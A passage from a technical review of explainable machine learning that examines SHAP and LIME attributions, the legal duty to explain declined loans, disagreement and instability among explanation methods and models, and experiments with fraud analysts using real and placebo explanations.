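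They prove that these requirements conflict with the rules behind Marginal Contribution Feature Importance. Those rules define a feature's importance as the largest contribution it makes to any set of other features, so that it doesn't lose credit to another feature with the same information. An example with two applicants shows the conflict. For the first, age and income are interchangeable, and either one alone has the full value of 1. For the second, they are worth 1 together and nothing alone. Age's largest contribution is 1 for each applicant, so its average importance is 1. But if we average the values first, age and income are each worth 0.5 alone and 1 together, so age never contributes more than 0.5.

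The Shapley value gives age 0.5 either way, because it is itself an average. The conflict is therefore a problem for people who want the largest contribution, not for SHAP users. (SHAP users have a smaller problem of their own. In the fraud model, each feature's signed scores average zero over all payments, so a useful global score has to average their sizes instead.)

A second theorem does affect SHAP. Harel and colleagues require that if a model predicts the data perfectly, its features have the same importance in the model as in the data. If the data include height in both centimeters and inches, a model may use only one of them, although both are equally informative about the outcome. SHAP's rules can satisfy the requirement only if every set of features has a value of zero. So a SHAP score for a fraud model is unreliable evidence about fraud itself, however accurate the model is. Harel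 and colleagues don't claim that their requirements are the only sensible ones, and someone who wants to explain only the model can drop this one.

### Uses that remain

In all these results, SHAP scores still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. An analyst may want that breakdown, as long as nobody reads it as showing what would happen if the features changed.

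Attributions can also suggest what to investigate. Günther and colleagues consider their negative results less of a problem for exploring data and debugging code than for legal or safety-critical decisions. An engineer who sees a high score for the device can change the device in a few payments and check the predictions. If the score was misleading, the engineer loses only a few minutes. A rejected applicant usually can't run the model, so a misleading score may go uncorrected.

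### Alone or only in combination

Oh's standalone and in-context effects come from localized case-based feature importance, an attempt to test the model in more specific ways. It was developed from a global method that sorts correctly classified cases into four groups: the feature suffices alone, the other features suffice without it, either suffices, or only the combination does. The new method does something similar for a single prediction by comparing the model's outputs for four inputs: the case itself, the case with one feature replaced, a background case with only that feature copied from the case, and the background case unchanged.

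Besides the standalone and in-context effects, these outputs give a third, the effect of the other features when the one being explained is replaced. For the small payment from a new device, the features other than the device have an effect of −0.20, because the score averages 0.10 when only the device is replaced and 0.30 for a background payment.

This third effect shows why the device has no influence here. In a contrasting example, a new device or a foreign card triggers the alert, and half of all payments have each feature. For a payment with both, the device's standalone effect is +0.25 and its in-context effect is again 0, but the card alone also has an effect of +0.25. Oh labels the device "redundant" because the card triggers the alert without it. In the small payment, the amount doesn't trigger the alert, so the device's label is "gated" instead. The other four labels are inactive,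 standalone, amplified and reversed.

In tests on models with known logic, measures of interaction strength did not distinguish redundant features from gated ones at all, while the labels identified each kind about three-quarters of the time. The method was slightly worse than specialized measures at finding which pairs of features interact, and Oh doesn't claim it is better. Applying the same labels to Shapley interaction scores worked about as well, so the gain comes mainly from asking a more specific question rather than from a better calculation.

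The effects are still averages over background data, and the labels depend on a threshold for what counts as a relevant effect. For the $100 payment, the amount's standalone and in-context effects are both +0.2 in both models, the same as its SHAP score, even though near $100 one model's score rises with the amount and the other's falls. Running each model once more, on a payment of $110, would tell them apart.

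## Declined loans: one applicant, several explanations

A declined loan applicant usually gets only a letter and, unlike a fraud analyst, can't rerun the model to check a doubtful explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender with a complex model therefore has to reduce each refusal to about four reasons, and it can conveniently take them from the top of a SHAP or LIME list.

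Regulation B is changing, though mostly in areas other than the duty to give reasons. The November 2025 proposal from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, dealt with unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and left that duty unchanged. *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) reports that the bureau withdrew the older opinion in June to avoid confusion with a coming revision. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued the bureau on October 29 for removing or narrowing three of the rule's protections.

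The main European Union ruling so far is case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not.

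Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers credit scoring of individuals but not fraud detection. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission later proposed postponing most of the requirements for high-risk systems.

These laws ask for different things. "Principal reasons" calls for a ranking, while the court's suggestion calls for a statement about what would have changed the outcome. Even a ranking requires a comparison, and the commentary on Regulation B allows at least two. The lender may look for the items on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose a simple scorecard awards points for income and payment history:

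| Points for | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 38 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 27 | 45 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 15 points on income and 8 on payment history, so the letter would list income first. Compared with those who just passed, the person lost 7 points on income and 15 on payment history, so payment history would come first. For an additive scorecard, the points lost in the first comparison are exact SHAP scores with the signs reversed. Choosing between the two comparisons is the same as choosing the background data for SHAP, and lenders had to make that choice long before SHAP existed.

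### One model, several methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the explanations often disagreed.

The interviews also showed what people count as a disagreement. Most looked at the top 5 to 10 features and cared whether two lists contained the same ones, in the same order and with the same signs. Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 of the 25 thought the numbers were not comparable, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

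Krishna and colleagues therefore measure disagreement without using the sizes of the scores. Suppose two methods explain why a model gave an applicant a high risk of default, and we compare the top four features:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio (+) | Debt ratio (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Late payments (+) | Loan amount (+) |
| 4 | Loan amount (+) | Age of account (+) |

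- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists: here ¾.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position: ½, for the debt ratio and income.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign but not the same position: ½, for the debt ratio and the loan amount.
- Signed rank agreement requires both: ¼, for the debt ratio alone.

Two further measures compare how the two methods order the features the user has selected. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

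The opposite signs for income can both be correct if the first method is SHAP and the second reports a slope. This applicant's low income raised the risk above average, and more income would lower it. One of the data scientists described a loan denial where one method gave bankruptcy a positive score and another a negative one, and concluded that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That conclusion doesn't follow unless the two methods measure the same thing.

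In experiments with four real datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which, if either, they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do. At a bank, the official reasons given to an applicant would then depend partly on which explanation method a data scientist prefers.

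Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question first and then querying the model, which would avoid many of these conflicts. If the applicant needs to know whether a lower debt ratio would have secured the loan, the bank can lower the ratio in the application and rerun the model.

### One decision, several models

Even if all lenders used the same explanation method, the reasons could still depend on the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the method fixed and trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets, including three from banking and credit. Four of the models were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression. The study then kept only the test cases for which all five predicted the same class, about 68% of the total, and computed each model's SHAP scores.

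Five models make ten pairs for every case, which gave 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. On the 20 datasets where the study compared the top three features, the two models differed on at least one feature in 76.8% of comparisons and shared none in 8.0%.

In an example from census data, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same predictions about whether 200 people had high incomes. The leading features were marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, so a compliance officer would worry about marital status in the first model and sex in the second.

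The models had similar accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% and XGBoost 82.7%. They only had to agree on the class, so one model could predict a default risk near 100% for an applicant while another predicted a risk barely above the cut-off. These differences in accuracy and predicted risk may account for some of the disagreement between their explanations.

#### Does the type of model decide the explanation?

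Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause. Two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana offers a theorem to explain this difference, based on the fact that trees can represent interactions and linear models can't. According to the theorem, if the process behind the data contains an interaction, trees will agree with each other more than with linear models, and more data will not close the gap.

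The fraud score 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.6ad illustrates the mechanism, but it is also a counterexample to the theorem. A tree can represent this score exactly, and the best-fitting line is −0.05 + 0.4a + 0.3d. With a cut-off of 0.5, both raise an alert only for large payments from new devices. For a large payment from a known device, their SHAP scores are:

| Model | Amount | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | +0.125 | −0.225 |
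| Line | +0.20 | −0.15 |

Ranked by absolute size, the device comes first in the tree and the amount comes first in the linear model, so the interaction has changed the main reason. But the paper's measure uses signed scores, which rank the amount above the device in both models. The two models' orders also match for the other three payments, so the correlation is perfect despite a very large interaction. An interaction can make trees and linear models disagree, but it doesn't always do so.

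The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers most important has a different weakness. On identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.37. But *The Attribution Impossibility* notes that XGBoost produces the same model whatever the seed, unless it trains on random samples of the rows or features. The study used default settings, which normally don't sample either. The two XGBoost models were probably identical, so we can't use their agreement to judge the effect of retraining.

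Comparing three types of model is more informative. The average correlation was 0.83 between two linear models, 0.72 between two tree-based models and 0.55 between two neural networks. Between models of different types it was 0.51 to 0.53, so two neural networks correlated hardly more than a neural network and a forest did. Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression could come from the software, since the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. Sampling noise was small in repeated runs, but the two versions of SHAP may treat unknown features differently.

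#### A reliability score

For practical use, Thackshanaramana proposes a score that measures how well several models agree on the explanation of one case:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρᵢⱼ

Here k is the number of models that make the same prediction, ρᵢⱼ is the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of models i and j, and R is the average of these correlations over all pairs of models. A lender would report an explanation with confidence if R is above 0.7, call it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and treat no single explanation as definitive below 0.5.

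To test the score, the study computed R from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth agreed in 89.2% of cases with R above 0.7 and in 34.1% of those with R below 0.5. These numbers probably make the score look somewhat better than it is, because the thresholds came from the same data. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the score also requires several models, which a lender may have only while choosing between them.

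R measures stability across models, not faithfulness. SHAP could give misleading explanations in the same way for all five models. And if the bank's model refused the loan because of income, an explanation that cites income is correct, even if the four models the bank never used would have relied on debt. The score is most useful before deployment, as a warning that the choice of model will determine which reasons applicants receive.

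### Low income or high debt?

Applicants with low incomes often have high debts relative to income, and a model can use either feature to detect much the same risk. Suppose two models estimate the risk of default as follows, where i = 1 for a low income and r = 1 for a high debt ratio:

- Model A: 0.1 + 0.5i + 0.1r
- Model B: 0.1 + 0.1i + 0.5r

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Model A | Model B |
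|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 45% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low income only | 5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| High debt ratio only | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both problems | 45% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the models give identical scores to nine applicants in ten. If the two small groups default equally often, the models are equally accurate. With replacement values drawn from all applicants, model A's SHAP scores for an applicant with both problems are 0.25 for income and 0.05 for debt. Model B's are 0.05 for income and 0.25 for debt.

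*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking can have three properties in such a situation:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same when another equally good model replaces the current one.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features.

A complete ranking has to put either income or debt first. Suppose it puts income first. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for model B. But model B relies more on debt, so the ranking is not faithful to model B. The same argument with the features swapped rules out putting debt first.

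To solve this, the paper recommends giving up completeness. A method called DASH trains many models, 25 or more in most of the examples, and averages the sizes of their SHAP scores. Averaged over models A and B, income and debt each get 0.15, so the letter would give them jointly as the main reasons.

By the definition above, this tie is not faithful to model A or model B, since each ranks the features in a clear order. It would count as faithful only under a weaker definition, which requires only that a ranking never contradict the model. This tie could mislead an applicant whom model A has turned down with a cut-off of 0.5. Raising income would lower the applicant's risk to 0.2 and secure the loan, but reducing debt would lower it only to 0.6, and the bank would refuse again. The averaged explanation reasonably describes what models trained on these data tend to use, but this applicant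 needs to know what the bank's own model used.

#### When the order flips

Correlated features make rankings unstable only if they are also about equally important, because chance then decides which of them the model uses more. Boosted trees are prone to this because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Once the model has used income, debt can explain only what is left. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a theoretical ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the first feature's importance and the second's, or about 5 for a correlation ρ of 0.9. In the paper's experiments with single-split trees, the ratio was only about 2. Random forests build their trees independently, so the imbalance should shrink as the number of trees grows.

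In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five features measured correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and three were unrelated. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% had a top reason that depended on which of 25 models was used. This figure appears to include applicants for whom only one model gave a different reason. If so, any two models would differ less often. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. A letter citing "insufficient income" would cover both, although wording can become too broad to be specific.

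On real German credit data, an applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped order in the importance ranking in 40% of comparisons. But on data from the American platform Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so their order was stable.

The paper also reports unstable rankings in 52 of 77 public datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the retrained models, so the result doesn't mean that most rankings in those datasets are unreliable.

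#### Scores for one applicant

All these global scores are averages over many applicants, which can hide changes in individual scores. Suppose income gets scores of 0.1 and 0.3 for two applicants, and after retraining it gets 0.3 and 0.1. Its global score is 0.2 both times, although both applicants' scores have changed. Across retrained models, the variance of an average score can't exceed the average variance of the individual scores, so scores for single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones.

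*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that rankings for single cases are at least as unstable as global ones. That requires the further assumption that the gap between two features is the same for individual applicants as it is globally, which may not hold if importance varies from case to case. Suppose income outranks debt by 0.3 for half of the applicants and debt outranks income by 0.3 for the rest. The two features are tied globally, so the slightest change in the model can flip their order, yet every applicant's own ranking is stable. A check of the global ranking can therefore give a false alarm about individual letters as well as miss a problem with them.

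### Training a model to save money

Lenders also affect their explanations when they choose what a model optimizes. Approving a large loan that defaults costs more than approving a small one that does, so some models weight each mistake by its cost during training. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) tested how this weighting affects SHAP and LIME explanations.

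The study used four public datasets, ranging from 1,000 German loans to 112,915 American ones, and four types of model: boosted trees, logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Each model had an ordinary version and a cost-sensitive one. In most of the cost-sensitive versions, approving a borrower who defaulted cost 75% of the loan, while refusing a good borrower cost the lost revenue, adjusted for what the bank could expect from lending the money to someone else. The cost-sensitive random forest used the same costs differently, to choose its splits.

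To vary how rare defaults were, the researchers resampled the training data so that defaulters made up between 1% and 30%. They trained each model 25 times at every level and explained its predictions for the same 300 applicants. They used two measures of stability:

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's importance across the 25 runs, divided by its mean. They averaged it over all features for each applicant.
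- Sequential rank agreement is based on the variance of a feature's rank. For example, a feature that ranks second, third and fourth in three runs has a variance of 1. Only features that reached the top ten in at least one run count.

Higher values mean less stability on both measures. On the first measure, cost-sensitive models had less stable explanations at every default rate in all four datasets, for both SHAP and LIME. Explanations also became less stable as defaults became rarer, especially below 5%, and those for the cost-sensitive models deteriorated more.

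One exception was the largest dataset, where the original default rate was 6.7% and explanations also became less stable when the researchers raised it to 25% or more. The rankings mostly followed the same pattern, but in two datasets SHAP's rankings did not become steadily less stable as defaults became rarer. For the German loans, LIME's rankings were not consistently less stable under cost-sensitive training.

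The German data are also very small for this experiment. By the study's sampling rule, a training set with 1% defaulters contains only about seven, and hardly any model could learn a stable pattern from so few people. The first measure also has a weakness, because a trivial feature whose importance fluctuates near zero can affect the average as much as the most important one.

Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that cost-sensitive training blurs the relationship between features and defaults, since a few expensive loans can strongly influence what the model learns. That is plausible, but each run trained a new model on new data, so the SHAP and LIME explanations may have accurately reflected real changes in the models. Even so, applicants would get different reasons after every update.

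The financial benefit that might justify this instability is uncertain. Cost-sensitive boosted trees cut the expected cost by 55% compared with giving every applicant the average default rate, while ordinary boosted trees cut it by 29%. But the cost-sensitive version was trained to minimize expected cost. The two models' savings from actual yes-or-no decisions were almost equal (0.49 and 0.48), and the differences in savings among all eight models were not statistically significant. The cost-sensitive version's probabilities also had a larger average squared error than a forecast that assigned everyone the same risk.

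A lender can avoid the problem by training an ordinary model and accounting for the costs afterwards, when it sets the cut-off for each loan. SHAP and LIME explain the model's raw output, so the choice of cut-off doesn't change their importance scores.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank often has no reason to look for the most informative explanation, which makes the applicant's problem worse. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. Engineers who debug their own model are in a cooperative setting. A declined loan is adversarial because the applicant may want evidence of discrimination, while the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest.

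Their argument has three steps:

1. The methods and models leave room for many explanations of the same decision, with no agreed standard for choosing among them.
2. The bank makes the choice, and its interests are opposed to the applicant's.
3. The bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best, and the applicant can't detect this.

Without lying, the bank can change the leading reason for a declined loan through its choice of explanation method, background data or model. If the leading reason would be an applicant's postcode under one model and their income under an equally accurate one, a bank that fears a discrimination claim has an incentive to choose the second. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations.

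The first step of the argument is well supported for lists of important features, as the disagreements between methods show. It is weaker for a precise claim, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher." Bordt and colleagues also criticize these counterfactual explanations, and a bank can indeed choose among many changes that would have reversed its decision. But someone with access to the model can check whether each claim is true by running the model once.

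#### Checking from outside

Applicants could try to catch a misleading bank by pooling their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can require an enormous number of cases. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions within some region around the applicant. LIME and gradient methods fit this description at least approximately, as does Anchors, which looks for a region where the decision stays mostly the same.

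The auditor receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate how many of the explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its simple rule disagrees with the model too often within the region the rule covers. To judge one explanation, the auditor needs to see decisions about other applicants in the same region, so smaller regions require a larger sample.

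With many features, the regions can be extremely small. Suppose the region's range for each feature includes half of all applicants. With 20 independent features, only about one applicant in a million falls within all the ranges (½ multiplied by itself 20 times). An auditor with 100,000 letters would usually find nobody else in the region, so no other letter could contradict the explanation, even if the bank had made it up.

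Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations in this way when the data have many features, even if a campaigning organization coordinates them. Even a successful audit wouldn't be enough to trust an explanation, which can match the model in its region and still mislead in other ways. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP score doesn't correspond to a rule for any particular region, but this leaves an outsider with even less to check.

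The result depends on the auditor being unable to choose which applications to submit or to look inside the model. A regulator that could change one feature at a time and see the new score would not have to wait for a similar applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving auditors greater access as the way forward. Banks may object that their models are trade secrets, but the ruling in C-203/22 already addresses a version of that problem. It requires the company to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

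Bordt and colleagues even doubt that an auditor with access needs the explanations. An auditor concerned about discrimination can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing the decisions on otherwise identical applications from men and women. This argument is convincing for auditors, but such tests don't help an applicant who wants to know what to do before applying again. A counterfactual that the bank has to honor would be more useful to that applicant than either the explanations or the tests.

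### Models that need no separate explanation

According to Bordt and colleagues, the only way to remove all of a bank's discretion over its explanations is to forbid black-box models for such decisions and favor models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this view, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. She also disputes that interpretability has to reduce accuracy, particularly for tables of meaningful features, which are what lenders mostly have.

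The credit data only partly support the claim about accuracy. In experiments by Ballegeer and colleagues, ordinary boosted trees rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower 84% of the time, compared with 78% for logistic regression. That is a considerable difference for a large bank. But logistic regression is one of the simplest interpretable models, and more flexible ones, such as additive models with a curve for each feature, may close part of the gap.

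An interpretable model removes one source of dispute. In a scorecard, the points for income are part of the calculation that produced the decision, so the bank can't substitute a more convenient account of them. The bank still has to choose a comparison before it can name the principal reasons, as the example with income and payment history showed. A regulator could settle the choice by prescribing one comparison for everyone.

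Correlated features remain a problem even then. *The Attribution Impossibility* points out that Lasso, a common way to keep linear models short, tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. A scorecard built this way might use income and ignore the debt ratio, and a slightly different sample of past loans could have led to the opposite choice. The applicant would learn the true reason for the refusal, but next year's scorecard might give a different reason for the same finances.

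## Fraud review at an online retailer: do explanations help?

An online retailer might show explanations to its fraud analysts in the hope of better or faster decisions, whereas a lender gives reasons because the law requires them. Researchers can measure whether the retailer's explanations help, because an analyst takes about a minute per payment and the retailer later learns which payments were fraudulent.

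*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) report experiments that did this at the same large online retailer, with the same three professional analysts. The retailer uses a random forest to score every payment from 0 to 1000. It automatically approves payments below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the rest, along with some payments that special rules pick out, so they mostly see explanations for payments with inconclusive scores. This is a harder test than explaining obvious fraud. For each payment, analysts also see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history.

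### Data first, then the score, then explanations

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 payments from the review band, half of them fraudulent, and ran the experiment in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the payment's data. The second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation used plain language to list the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The analysts could approve or decline each payment.

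| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

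The score made the analysts 25% faster (p < 0.01) but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss, a drop that was significant at the study's 10% level (p = 0.08). Explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant. Analysts were significantly faster with explanations than with the data alone, but their speed did not differ significantly between explanations and the score alone. They decided faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME or SHAP.

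Explanations may still have had an effect, even though the gains weren't statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the gains were only 5.5 to 8.7 points. A standard test on the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.06 for SHAP's gain alone, and about 0.17 after correcting for testing three methods.

Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless write that explanations produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy in the first experiment. They repeat this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, the version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. But Jesus and colleagues say explicitly that the increase was not significant. The only significant difference in accuracy they report is the drop when the score appeared.

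Analysts agreed with each other most often when they saw LIME explanations (84.6% of pairs of decisions) and least often when they saw only the score (63.3%). But these percentages appear to come from only 13 payments that analysts had in common for LIME and 10 for the score, far too few to support a conclusion.

### The same reason nine times out of ten

After each explanation, the analysts rated how much it had helped them. They rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect this was because LIME's explanations were too similar.

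| | LIME | SHAP | TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that appeared in at least one explanation, out of 111 | 34 | 89 | 107 |

LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. An analyst who sees the same reason for nine out of ten payments will probably start to ignore it.

However, nobody measured how much the model's own reliance on features varied between these payments, so the explanations could be similar because LIME was wrong or because the model really did rely on the same features. Error is quite likely, because LIME's usual neighborhood is wide enough to average out most local variation. Jesus and colleagues tried different settings, but they judged them by LIME's own measure of fit, which can look acceptable even when an explanation misses an interaction. On the other hand, all the payments came from the review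 band and may have been more alike than payments in general, so the forest may really have relied on one feature for nearly all of them.

Variety in the features isn't evidence that the explanations are accurate either. A program that picked six features at random for each payment would soon have used all 111, more than TreeInterpreter used.

The three methods often disagreed about the same payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53.0% of their six features in common, SHAP and LIME 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%, or only one or two features. All three pairs overlapped more than two random lists would, which is about 5%.

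Someone with access to the forest could settle the question about LIME. For each payment, they could change the feature LIME names most often and record how far the score moves, or they could use one of the measures of local importance from the bike-rental data. If the score moved by a similar amount almost every time, LIME's repeated explanation would be accurate, even if the analysts found it tedious.

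### A second experiment that counts money

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. About 15% of payments in the review band are fraudulent, not half as in the first experiment. Analysts can also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, and mistakes on larger payments cost more. The second experiment reproduced all three conditions and used 500 payments in each arm.

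To measure the cost of mistakes, they defined percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = Σ v × [(β + δλ) × B + α × M] / Σ v × (1 + λ) × G

Here v is the value of a payment in dollars. B is 1 if the analyst blocked a legitimate payment, M is 1 if the analyst missed a fraudulent one, and G is 1 for every legitimate payment; otherwise they are 0. The other values came from the retailer's data and from talking to the analysts:

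- λ = 3: a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- β = 0.5: a blocked customer has a 50% chance of not completing the purchase some other way.
- δ = 0.1: a blocked customer has a 10% chance of leaving for good.
- α = 3: missing a fraud costs three times the payment, including penalties from card companies and the risk of attracting more fraud.

(The paper prints α as −3. With that sign, missed fraud would count as a gain and the losses in the results would come out negative, so the formula needs +3.)

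Blocking a legitimate $100 payment therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews a hundred $100 payments, 15 of them fraudulent. The 85 legitimate ones could bring in $34,000, counting future purchases. Approving everything would lose $4,500, or 13.2% of that, and declining everything would lose $6,800, or 20%.

These choices would rank very differently by accuracy. Approving everything would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any arm of the experiment.

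The study had seven arms: data only, data and score, the three explanation methods, and two placebos. One placebo listed features picked at random, and the other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

| Arm | Revenue lost (PDR) | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time | Time without escalation penalty |
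|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

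The published times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated payment, on the assumption that a senior analyst then decides correctly. The last column shows the times without this penalty.

The score again made the analysts faster, by 28 seconds on average (p = 0.0001), but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. Accuracy rose this time (p = 0.03), mainly because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They didn't catch more fraud, so the revenue lost hardly changed.

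None of the explanation methods significantly reduced the revenue lost or improved accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14, both significant differences. Roughly 10 seconds of each slowdown remain after subtracting the escalation penalty. One analyst later described carefully reading and double-checking the explanations, which would account for some of this time.

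Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant financial difference between arms under any of the many cost assumptions they tried, such as a penalty for missed fraud of one to six times the payment. But they didn't test whether the arms were equivalent, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 39% of them with real explanations and 49% with the score alone. That gap could be due to chance, but it would be expensive if it were real.

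#### More confidence, same decisions

The analysts felt that explanations helped. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the data, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Only the increases for LIME and TreeInterpreter were significant compared with the score alone. Analysts also rated the available information more highly when they had explanations. But they did not escalate fewer payments, although one would expect fewer escalations if they really felt less need for a second opinion.

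LIME had the highest ratings on both questions. This weakens the idea that analysts disliked LIME because its explanations were so similar, since these were the same analysts and the retailer's model was again a random forest. However, the analysts were asked about the explanation in the first experiment, and about whether they were confident and had enough information in the second.

#### Placebo explanations

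The placebo arms test whether explanations are useful, much as scrambled weights test whether they are faithful. If a meaningless list works as well as a real one, any benefit can't come from the real list's information about the model. Random features and irrelevant details both did about as well as real explanations on money and accuracy.

The analysts were less confident with both placebos than with real explanations. With the placebos, they also rated the available information lower than when they had no score or explanation, although all the usual data were still on the screen. They could apparently tell plausible explanations from implausible ones, but the plausible ones didn't help them make better decisions.

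Analysts took longer with SHAP than with random features (p = 0.08, significant at the 10% level), but the difference disappears without the escalation penalty. They escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 1.2% with random features, and the penalty for those two extra percentage points adds 12 seconds to the average, slightly more than the whole gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that analysts read real explanations more carefully or, as Amarasinghe and colleagues propose, that they had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones.

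The experiment can't show whether the real explanations were correct. Even a perfectly faithful list might have been no more helpful, because it would have shown why the model was unsure but not whether the payment was fraudulent.

#### Three analysts and a fixed order

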